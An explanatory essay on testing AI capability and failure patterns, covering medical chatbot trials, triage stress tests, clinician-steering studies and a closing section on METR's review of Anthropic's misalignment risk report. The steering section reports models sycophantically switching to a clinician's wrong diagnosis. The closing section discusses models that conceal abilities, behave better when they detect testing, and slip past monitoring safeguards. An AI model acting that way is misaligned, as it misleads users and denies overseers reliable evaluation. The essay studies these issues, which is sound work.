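None of these experiments varied whether people thought the system was intelligent. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) came closer by varying only the system's name. In its first study, 397 people each rated a system under one of ten names. "Artificial intelligence" sounded more complex and more capable than "decision support system", and more like a person than "computer program". But the name made no significant difference when people compared the system with humans on 13 tasks. Whatever it was called, they rated it about as good as a person at reading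 X-rays and MRI scans, and worse than a person at making a diagnosis.

In the second study, 622 people read about workplace decisions made by either a system or a human manager. Overall, they trusted the system more when it was called a "sophisticated statistical model" or an "algorithm" than when it was called "artificial intelligence". But the effect depended on the task. "Sophisticated statistical model" was the most trusted name for a system evaluating staff and the least trusted for one assigning maintenance work. The participants never saw the system make a mistake, so the study can't show whether its name affects how well people catch mistakes. The study also took place before ChatGPT gave most people their own experience of AI.

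In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults how capable they thought ChatGPT was of reasoning, planning, happiness, fear and other mental states. The participants also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change each answer after seeing ChatGPT's choice. People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence took its advice more often, while those who credited it with more feeling took it slightly less often. Belief in its consciousness was not associated with taking more advice.

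The researchers had copied the advice they attributed to ChatGPT from people who did the task earlier. It was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants themselves. When the advice contradicted them, participants switched 58% of the time, which left their accuracy almost unchanged. Those who received better advice did not rate ChatGPT as more intelligent, even when they gave their ratings after seeing the advice.

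This result fits the idea that people who think a system is intelligent trust it too much, but doesn't establish it. The researchers measured beliefs rather than changing them, so a general liking for technology could explain both the high ratings and the willingness to take advice. Following the advice also left participants no worse off on average.

The effect of denying intelligence is even less well studied. No published experiment appears to have persuaded one group that a system is really intelligent and another that it is not, then counted how many of its mistakes each group caught. Langer and colleagues came nearest, because "computer program", one of the names they tested, is roughly what a sceptic would call a language model. But changing a system's name is a weak substitute for arguing that it is not intelligent. The idea that sceptics grow careless about unusual failures is plausible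 but untested, as is the broader claim that arguing about intelligence draws attention away from failures.

### Patients who consult a chatbot

There is much better evidence on what happens when people use medical models, whatever they believe about them. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Oxford with 1,298 people in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants imagined that they had the symptoms, chose one of five levels of care from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Some had to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a model that searches the internet before it answers. The rest used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

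The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and then checked what each model had told the people who consulted it.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

With each of the three models, users named a relevant condition in their final answers less than 35% of the time. People without a model did significantly better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming one. GPT-4o named a relevant condition about 29 percentage points less often in conversations with users than when it was given the full scenario, and users' final answers named one at least 31 points less often than the conversations did.

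The first loss was mostly a failure of communication. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's opening message left out important information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. A doctor would have asked, since patients often don't know which symptoms matter. But model errors also caused some of the loss. One model gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem, and another told a British user to call the Australian emergency number. Two users described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

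The second loss seems to reflect users' difficulty in recognising good advice, which the models made harder by suggesting mostly irrelevant conditions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were relevant, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. A clearer ranking from the model might have helped more than warning users to be careful. The scoring also favoured long lists, because one relevant condition was enough.

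The models' own errors mattered more when choosing the level of care. Given the full scenario, the models chose the right level only 56% of the time on average. Users of each model did so about 44% of the time or less, no better than people without a model. Perfect communication would have raised users only to the models' accuracy, so nearly half the patients would still have sought the wrong level of care.

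Beliefs about intelligence played only a small visible part. Two users seem to have relied on the model because it seemed humanlike to them, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another user withheld some information to test whether the model's suggestions were right.

Ordinary tests would not have predicted these results. Models sometimes scored above 80% on licensing exam questions about conditions for which their users scored below 20% in the trial. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patient named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but its scores did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. The models in the trial date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better exam scores will help real users.

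### Emergencies and a relative's reassurance

The stress test of ChatGPT Health described earlier involved no users. The researchers entered complete cases and asked for one of four levels of urgency, so any failure came from the product or from the test. According to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the product underrated emergencies in 33 of 64 responses, or 52%. The 64 responses covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In all 128 responses in a supplementary test, the product correctly sent cases of stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta to the emergency department.

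The failures were therefore concentrated in emergencies that develop gradually. In one asthma case, the product identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of failing breathing but played it down because the patient could still speak in full sentences. It also overestimated urgency, recommending a doctor's visit for 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home.

In some versions of each case, a friend or relative played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, where doctors would accept either of two neighbouring levels of urgency, the product's recommendation shifted in 8 of 240 responses without such a remark and in 32 of 240 with one, a rise from 3.3% to 13.3%. The paper reports this as an odds ratio of 11.7, which is easy to misread as a twelvefold increase. Of all 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 that followed a remark stayed within the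 range doctors would accept. The remark had no significant effect in clear-cut cases. A dismissive remark can therefore change the product's recommendation, but the study gives little reason to think that such remarks would often stop it from recommending hospital in an obvious emergency.

A stranger failure involved a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The product displayed a link to a crisis line in all 16 responses when the case contained only his symptoms and history. When the researchers added normal blood test results, it never displayed the link. Blood tests don't show whether someone needs a crisis line, and few clinicians would make this mistake.

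Researchers dispute how much of the 52% is due to the model and how much to the test. The original test required a single-letter answer and did not let the model ask the patient questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same cases to six leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, varying both the wording of the case and the form of the answer. They measured how often the models underrated the urgency of the four emergency cases.

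| | Answer as a letter | Answer in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | 21% | 50% |

Every prose answer to a patient-style message that was scored as a failure told the patient to be seen the same day, which the scoring categorized as "within 24 to 48 hours". For suspected ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones at once, and to go to the emergency department if the levels were high or they couldn't check. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers considered this advice safe. The same doctor disagreed with the original study's classification of the asthma patient as needing to go to the emergency department immediately.

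These results weaken the 52% as an estimate of how often the product endangers people, but they don't show that the product is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in their region. They also used one basic version of each of the four cases. In the original data, ChatGPT Health underrated one of those four versions.

In 60% of their prose answers, the advice depended on something the patient still had to check or report. Such a plan is sound if the patient follows it through, but users in the Oxford study often failed to use a model's good suggestions in their own decisions. A patient who remembers "get seen today" but forgets the part about ketones could wait at home with a potentially fatal condition. Neither study could measure this problem.

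Newer models still underrate some serious cases when they work alone. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on patients' questions about breathing problems. Among 50 high-risk responses from each model, ChatGPT-5.5 underrated the urgency in 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11.

### Doctors who steer the model

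Patients often tell a model too little, while doctors may add what they already believe about a case. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested eight models under 21 settings, which differed mainly in how much the model reasoned before answering. Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone. It then received the same case with a clinician's reasoning attached and an instruction to do its own analysis.

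When the clinician's list included the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of this gain must come from copying, since the models had just read the answer on the list. When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

The misleading clinician also proposed harmful next steps that an inexperienced doctor might suggest. Experts rated some of these steps as potentially fatal. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, compared with 26% for GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting and 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its highest setting.

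The doctor makes the original mistake here, and the model would often have avoided it if it had answered first. Poor communication then makes the mistake harder to notice, because the model repeats the doctor's own idea and it looks like an independent second opinion. A doctor who was already unsure might have looked further without the model's agreement.

Lopez and colleagues also had the simulated clinician argue with the models. GPT-4o changed its answer every time when it was wrong and the clinician argued for the right diagnosis, but it also changed its answer 97% of the time when it was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. Its agreement is therefore almost no evidence that the clinician is right. GPT-5 with reasoning switched on changed its answer in about 27% of cases when the clinician was right and in 6% or 7% when the clinician was wrong. It rejected most good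 corrections, but when it did change its answer, that was some evidence that the clinician was right.

Opening the clinician's input with an admission of uncertainty, such as "I am not confident in my reasoning", restored most or all of the lost accuracy in the three models tested this way, without reducing the benefit of good input. Another remedy was to run a case 20 times and keep only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Across all the models, this cut the share of potentially fatal steps repeated from 32% to 5%, but it also removed about a fifth of the helpful ones. Neither remedy fully solved the problem. GPT-5 without extra reasoning repeated potentially fatal suggestions about as often even when the clinician admitted uncertainty or the instructions described the clinician as inexperienced.

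Most of this evidence comes from simulated clinicians, and no patients were involved. A further analysis of data from real collaborations between clinicians and AI found a similar shift towards the clinician's list of diagnoses. The share of cases in which GPT-4o's list had at least three diagnoses in common with the clinician's rose from 8% to 79% after GPT-4o saw the clinician's list.

### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

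Hospitals had trouble with medical AI before language models arrived. Epic's patient record software, used by many American hospitals, included a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. Hundreds of hospitals used the model, although few outsiders had checked it. In 2021 Wong and colleagues published an independent test in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, covering 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

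The model scored 0.63 on the scale used earlier for the pneumonia network, where guessing scores 0.5. Epic had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83. With the alarm set at a risk score of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis, or 67%. It still flagged 18% of all hospital stays, and staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

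The main fault was in the model. It raised no alert for most of the patients with sepsis, so doctors could not have corrected the problem by reading the alerts more carefully. The false alarms add another risk, because staff who find nothing wrong with seven out of eight flagged patients may stop hurrying to the next one. The study didn't measure how staff responded to the alerts.

Overreliance can evidently arise without any mistaken belief about intelligence. The sepsis model was a statistical score, and people could rely on it because it was inside software that hospitals already used and its developer's figures looked good.

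### Deployments that helped

The clearest success is in breast cancer screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, more than 100,000 women had mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with the help of AI. The AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Using AI reduced their reading by 44% and hardly increased false alarms.

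Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial therefore also counted cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, which screening may have missed. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2026 that there were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that the reduced reading did not cause more cancers to be missed.

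The trial's design made the problems seen at Oxford unlikely. The AI and the radiologist both had the whole mammogram, so nobody had to decide which symptoms to mention. A radiologist still read every mammogram and could overrule the AI. But if the AI gave a cancer a low score, only one radiologist would have the chance to catch it. The count of later cancers includes any that both the AI and the radiologist missed, regardless of which was more at fault.

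AI assistance does not always help radiologists. Bean and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which radiologists with AI did no better than radiologists without it, and both did worse than the AI alone. The radiologists who had AI made poor use of its good advice.

A language model has also helped in ordinary clinics. Korom and colleagues (2025) studied almost 40,000 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health. Some clinicians had a tool based on GPT-4o, and others worked without it. The tool checked clinicians' notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

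This tool reacts to what a clinician has already written, so it could in principle have echoed their mistakes, as the models did in the study by Lopez and colleagues. But it was designed to look for problems in the clinician's work, including the diagnosis, and clinicians had to look at the warning when the signal was red. Even then, the tool made little difference until the clinics encouraged staff to act on the warnings, which suggests that clinicians had been overlooking good advice. Fewer errors in the records should mean better care, but patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in how many later reported feeling better. Staff at OpenAI helped to run the study.

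## How to evaluate capability and failure pattern separately

A hospital considering a tool like the one in Nairobi needs to know how well the tool can do the job and which patients it will advise wrongly. Suppose the hospital wants it to answer the messages patients send at night. The tool would read each message along with the patient's record, then tell the patient to come in at once, see a doctor within two days or stay at home.

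### Measuring what the tool can do

"Good at triage" is too vague to test. The hospital should write down which patients the tool will serve, what information it will get, which answers it can give and who decides which answer is right. Deciding the right answer can be hard. Doctors disagreed, for example, about whether one asthma patient in the ChatGPT Health test needed the emergency department immediately. Two doctors should judge every test case without seeing the tool's answer, and a third should settle their disagreements. If reasonable doctors would accept either of two answers, both should count as right.

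The tool then needs clear instructions, a few solved examples and enough time to reason. Otherwise a low score may reflect a careless setup. The amount of reasoning can matter as much as the harness. With the harness from ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. More reasoning did not always raise the score, which was 35.2% with none and 17.5% with a little. A tester who tried only one setting could have badly misjudged the model.

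The best score anyone can get matters most to people worried about dangerous abilities, because an attacker will also look for a good setup. A hospital should pay more attention to the score in the setup it will run, with the same version, instructions and spending limit. A developer can serve both by publishing the results for every harness and setting.

### Changing a case to see how the answer changes

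An accuracy score on ordinary messages provides little information about the failure pattern. To learn more, the hospital can alter its test messages and decide in advance how a good tool would respond.

| Change to the message | What a good tool does |
|---|---|
| Leave out a fact that decides the answer, such as when the pain began | Asks for it or passes the message to a nurse |
| Replace a detail that matters, such as "ankle pain" with "chest pain" | Changes its recommendation |
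| Reword the message or add an irrelevant remark | Keeps its recommendation |
| Send the same message ten times | Gives the same recommendation each time |
| Offer only unsuitable options | Replies that none of them fits |

Most of these changes are versions of tests described earlier, such as those in which Gu and colleagues removed and swapped medical images. No single row is enough, because a tool that sends everyone to hospital passes the third and fourth, and one that always asks for more information passes the first. So the hospital should test each altered message together with its original, and count the pair as passed only if the tool handles both correctly.

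Repeating a test takes little effort and can reveal faults that a single run would miss. If a fault appears one time in ten, a single run has a 90% chance of missing it, while ten runs have only about a 35% chance.

Testing whether a tool knows when to decline requires a different scoring rule. Ordinary scoring gives no marks for declining, so a guess can only help. Suppose instead that a right answer earns one point, declining earns nothing and a wrong answer costs three. A tool with a chance p of being right can then expect

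p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points from answering, which is positive only if p is above 75%. A hospital that wants the tool to answer only when it is at least 90% sure should charge nine points for a wrong answer. It should also put the rule in the tool's instructions, since the tool can't otherwise know how cautious to be.

Doctors should next rate how much harm each error would do, without knowing which tool made it. The hospital should report severe errors as a separate number, because an average can hide a few of them among many trivial ones. It should also sort the errors by illness, age, language and anything else on record to look for clusters. If it checks 40 groups and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, it should expect about two false clusters, so it needs to confirm any cluster on new cases.

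Finally, doctors should judge the same messages without the tool's help, so the hospital can see how much their errors overlap with the tool's.

### Lessons from a horse and some babies

Psychologists who study animals and babies have long relied on changing one thing at a time, because their subjects can't explain what they are doing. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Mitchell suggests adapting their methods to AI and uses the case of a horse as a warning.

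Clever Hans was a horse who became famous in Berlin in 1904 for tapping out the answers to sums with his hoof. His owner seems to have been sincere, and Hans could also answer when other people asked. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested him with questioners who did not know the answer, and with blinkers that kept him from seeing the questioner. Hans mostly failed under both conditions. He had been relying on a remarkable ability to notice the small movements people made when he reached the right number of taps, so he was no use to anyone who didn't already know the answer.

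A triage tool could likewise take its answers from the staff. If a nurse has already ordered a heart test, the order in the patient's record suggests how worried she was, and a tool could do well by picking up such clues. Those clues would be missing at night, when the tool would get messages that no nurse had seen. The hospital can check for this by running the same cases with and without the staff's notes. Similarly, photographing each mole with and without a ruler could have shown how much rulers affected the skin cancer network's answers.

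Controls of this kind can also test an explanation that the original researchers had not considered. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that was trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. Most of the babies then reached for the helper, and the team concluded that babies judge others by how they behave. Five years later Damian Scarf and colleagues pointed out that the climber had bounced when it reached the top, which babies might enjoy. When Scarf's team made it bounce at the bottom instead, after the unhelpful push, most babies chose the character who pushed it down. Hamlin disputed their interpretation, but the two teams now disagreed about something that experiments could test.

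In The Yale Review, Mitchell writes that researchers in these fields spend years learning to design such experiments, and that AI researchers have not generally adopted their methods. Some clearly have, as in the experiments that swapped medical images or added irrelevant details about kiwis to arithmetic problems. Models are easier to study than babies in that an experimenter can run the same model a thousand times with no memory carried over between runs, but harder in that a model's training data may include a description of the experiment.

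### Whether a test measures what people think it measures

Psychologists say that a test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. A mathematics exam written in difficult English has poor construct validity for pupils who are still learning English, because it partly measures their English.

A test that is valid for people may not be valid for a model. Mitchell points out that people who write exams for humans assume that candidates have not memorised large parts of the internet. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. Its score on the older problems therefore probably measured memory as well as programming.

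*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) checked the validity of 63 tasks from common benchmarks. It required each benchmark's items to demand different amounts of the ability the benchmark claims to measure, and little of any other ability. Many benchmarks failed at least one of these requirements. A triage test would fail the first if every emergency in it were obvious, because it could not separate a good tool from an excellent one. It would fail the second if the patients wrote in slang that a tool might not know.

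Benchmark designers can also make items harder without demanding more of the ability being tested. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an exercise with ten simple additions that counts as correct only if all ten are right. Someone who gets each addition right 98% of the time will pass only about 82% of these exercises. Multiple-choice formats make items easier, since a candidate can sometimes guess the answer.

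Medical benchmarks have similar problems. Gu and colleagues had clinicians rate several benchmarks and found that they differed widely in how much reasoning they required and how much they depended on the images. But developers tend to quote the scores as if they all measured the same thing.

### Predicting failures from what a case demands

Zhou and colleagues also developed a way to predict which items a model will get wrong. An average score can't do this. For example, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics competition, but that figure gives the same forecast for the easiest problem as for the hardest.

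The method rates every item on 18 scales, which together form its demand profile. Eleven scales cover abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the item is and how much work it involves. Each scale starts at 0, for no demand, and most items fall between 0 and 5. In one well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding minds but 0 for working with quantities.

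A language model rates each item by following written guidelines, and its ratings agreed well with those of human raters. The team applied the scales to 16,108 items, which produced almost 290,000 ratings. They then gave the items to 15 language models and worked out each model's ability on each scale from how its success changed as the demands rose.

Comparing the two profiles lets us predict whether a model will succeed on an item. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and an item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the item demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2. The comparison also shows why the model fails, so we can try to fix the problem by improving that ability or simplifying that part of the item.

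To make forecasts more accurate, the team trained a small program on the demand ratings and each model's record of right and wrong answers. On new tasks and benchmarks, it predicted better than programs trained directly on the text of the questions. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a paper on measuring what models tend to do as well as what they can do, uses demand profiles similarly, to estimate the risk of a wrong answer before the model produces one. A hospital could use such an estimate to send a difficult message straight to a nurse.

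Demand profiles will probably work better for failures related to difficulty than for others, because the scales measure qualities that people recognise as making a task harder. If a tool misreads X-rays from one make of scanner, those X-rays may have the same profile as the ones it reads correctly. Near-identical prompts should have nearly identical profiles, but in the Google DeepMind test described earlier, a leading model usually failed only one of the four versions in a group. A profile might show that a model will get about one such prompt in 20 wrong without showing which one. The hospital would still need to alter cases to find faults that have little to do with difficulty.

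### Two triage tools with the same error rate

Once a hospital knows a tool's failure pattern, it can work out how many of the tool's errors a doctor would catch. For example, suppose two hypothetical triage tools each make 500 errors in 10,000 cases. Tool A errs on cases that doctors also find hard, so a doctor who checks its work catches only 20% of its errors. Tool B errs on cases that doctors find easy, so a doctor catches 90%.

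If doctors check every case, 400 of Tool A's errors and 50 of Tool B's remain. But few hospitals would pay doctors to check every case, and the number of errors left depends on which cases they skip. In the table, all of Tool A's errors are assumed to fall in the half of cases that doctors find harder, and all of Tool B's in the easier half.

| Cases that doctors check | Errors left with Tool A | Errors left with Tool B |
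|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 |
| A random half | 450 | 275 |
| The harder half | 400 | 500 |
| The easier half | 500 | 50 |
| All | 400 | 50 |

Unhumanlike errors can therefore be safer or more dangerous than humanlike ones, depending on the oversight. Tool B is much safer if doctors check every case. But the natural way to save time is to check only the cases that look difficult to them, and then they catch none of Tool B's errors, which makes Tool A safer. A hospital that bought Tool B would do better to have its doctors check the cases that look easy, though most doctors would probably consider that a waste of time.

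The harm depends on which cases the tool gets wrong as well as how many. Easy cases include obvious emergencies, and 50 remaining errors could do more harm than 400 if, in 20 of them, the tool told someone having a heart attack to stay at home.

Doctors may also catch fewer errors than expected if they see the tool's answer first. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which doctors who received wrong advice from a language model lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, despite 20 hours of training in how to use AI. If doctors caught 16 points fewer of Tool B's errors, 74% instead of 90%, a full check would leave 130 errors instead of 50.

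A check can also create errors, because doctors sometimes overrule a tool that is right. Each tool gets 9,500 cases right, so if doctors wrongly overruled 1% of those, they would add 95 errors. The check would still be worthwhile for Tool B, where it removes 450 errors, for a net reduction of 355. For Tool A it removes only 100, so the net reduction is 5 errors, and the check takes up the doctors' time. The hospital might do better to send Tool A's hard cases to a specialist.

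### Approving a tool and testing it again after updates

If most of the dangerous errors involve children, the hospital can use the tool for adults only instead of accepting or rejecting it for everyone. Amoei and colleagues also suggest first running the tool on real cases without showing staff its answers, then repeating the measurements with staff using it. Once the tool is in use, they would have a second doctor independently judge any case where the first doctor and the tool disagree. The hospital can do all this only if it is allowed to test the tool and see its logs, so it should secure those rights before signing the contract.

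The results apply only to the version the hospital tested. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* gives some idea of how much can change between versions. Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues (2025) had one language model play a patient and another play a doctor, while a third looked for mistakes in the conversation. In one conversation, the patient was taking ibuprofen. The doctor model proposed an antidepressant such as sertraline and mentioned no major interactions, although the combination raises the risk of bleeding in the stomach and gut. A program then turned each mistake into a short question that might provoke the same mistake.

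This produced 7,010 mistakes, and GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated 3,390 of them. Doctors checked 299 of the questions and confirmed only 211 distinct ones as valid, so a hospital should not rely on such questions until a doctor has read them. The team then gave the confirmed questions, including a few duplicates, to 12 models. The table shows how many each of three successive versions of GPT-5 answered correctly.

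| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 215 questions | 95 | 83 | 114 |
| 36 questions on heart safety | 19 | 19 | 30 |
| 24 questions on drug interactions | 14 | 7 | 9 |

GPT-5.1 did worse overall than GPT-5, the model it replaced. GPT-5.2 did best overall, but it answered fewer of the drug questions correctly than GPT-5 had. That drop could be chance, since there were only 24 questions, and a language model marked the answers. The drop would still be a good reason for a pharmacy to run more tests before switching to GPT-5.2.

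Amoei and colleagues point out that an update can also make a tool more accurate but less useful as a second reader, if its remaining errors shift to cases that doctors get wrong too. It can become less useful even without an update, if staff grow used to agreeing with it. Amoei and colleagues propose that the hospital keep measuring how often the tool and doctors make the same errors on samples of real cases, and give named people the power to pause the tool if shared errors increase.

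### Faults that tests miss and what testing costs

Testers choose how to alter a message based on what they think might go wrong. In the ChatGPT Health study, adding normal blood results made a crisis line disappear, and nobody at a hospital would think to test for that unless they had read about it. A list of known faults is therefore a poor guide to how many unknown ones remain.

Random samples of real cases can reveal faults nobody predicted, but they are slow to find rare ones. If a fault affects one message in 500, a monthly check of 200 random messages has about a 33% chance of including an example. Even if a tool makes no severe errors in 1,000 independent cases, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or 300 severe errors a year in a hospital that handles 100,000 messages annually. Statisticians call this the rule of three because the upper limit is about three divided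 by the number of cases.

Published tests also become less useful as they end up in training data. A hospital can avoid this by writing its own cases, keeping them private and replacing some every year.

Most of the cost is doctors' time. Running 1,000 messages in five versions, ten times each, means 50,000 runs, which a computer can do overnight. If two doctors each spend ten minutes on every original message, they need about 333 hours between them, and rating the harm of the errors takes more time. The hospital can reuse those judgements when the developer updates the model, but a small clinic could not afford them. Clinics with similar patients could share the work, though each would still have to check how its own staff use the tool.

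### What medical regulators ask for

Medical device law already requires part of this. In the United States, a company generally has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new device is safe and effective for a stated use, or substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, before selling it. European law requires a clinical evaluation and a plan for collecting evidence after the device goes on sale. A stated use is close to what a capability test needs because it specifies the task and some of the conditions.

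However, whether a product counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for, so a general-purpose chatbot may fall outside the definition even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

Regulators have said less about failure patterns. Amoei and colleagues reviewed the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in medical devices and the World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large models, both of which call for monitoring throughout a product's life. They write that such guidance also routinely calls for a person to oversee the AI, but seldom explains when that person should step in or how a hospital could find out whether the oversight helps. None of it explains how to measure whether a tool and its doctors fail on the same cases, and Amoei and colleagues know of no reporting standard that requires companies to publish such figures. Tool A and Tool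 B could therefore both meet a requirement for oversight by a doctor, even though the doctor's check would leave eight times as many errors with one tool as with the other.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

AI developers face a similar problem when they judge whether their own models could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes an argument with three main parts about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The first part is about capability, and claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal. The second is about what the models tend to do, and claims that severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour and that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. The third is about oversight, and claims that if a model did try to do something catastrophic, safeguards such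 as monitoring would be at least somewhat likely to prevent the harm.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, an organisation that tests leading models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed as their best guess that the risk from the models of July 2026 was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because alignment training or safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

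Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing, and the published criticism is sharp enough to suggest that the veto right did not soften the review much.

Limited capability is a perfectly good reason to think a model is safe for now. It stops being one when the model improves, as a simple calculation shows:

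chance of catastrophe = chance that the model is able to cause one × chance that it tries, if able × chance that safeguards fail, if it tries

Suppose, for illustration, that the three chances are 1%, 5% and 20%. Multiplied together, they give 0.01%, or one in 10,000. If a later model is certainly able to cause a catastrophe and nothing else changes, the result rises to 1%, a hundred times higher, although the alignment training and the safeguards are as good as before. The real increase could be larger, because a more capable model may also be better at getting past safeguards.

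This reason already seemed to be weakening in 2026. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in Anthropic's report, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve. METR still thought it was probably unable to fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices about what to measure. But the tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on its abilities.

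METR's second review, published in November, dealt with the risk that AI will speed up AI research, and METR had much more access to Anthropic's private data for it. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. It also found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, which neither review covers.

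Anthropic also raised its own rating of the risk from misalignment, from "very low" in its previous report to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report.

As capability grows, the case for safety must rest more on how a model behaves and whether safeguards work, and both are harder to establish. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. METR (2026) raised this concern in its review of an earlier Anthropic report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic lists it among the limitations of the August report. Pfungst could use blinkers to block a horse's view of cues, but removing every sign of a test from what a model reads is much harder. Safeguards can also lapse without anyone noticing. The August report disclosed a gap, unnoticed for eleven months, in one of the classifiers meant to guard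 against chemical and biological misuse (ai.rud.is).

A company that argues its model is safe because its capability is limited should therefore say in advance what level of ability would invalidate that argument, and what other evidence it would then need. Anthropic's early warning threshold could do this for research ability. But evaluators must be able to tell when a model crosses it, and Anthropic's best task-based tests of that ability have saturated.
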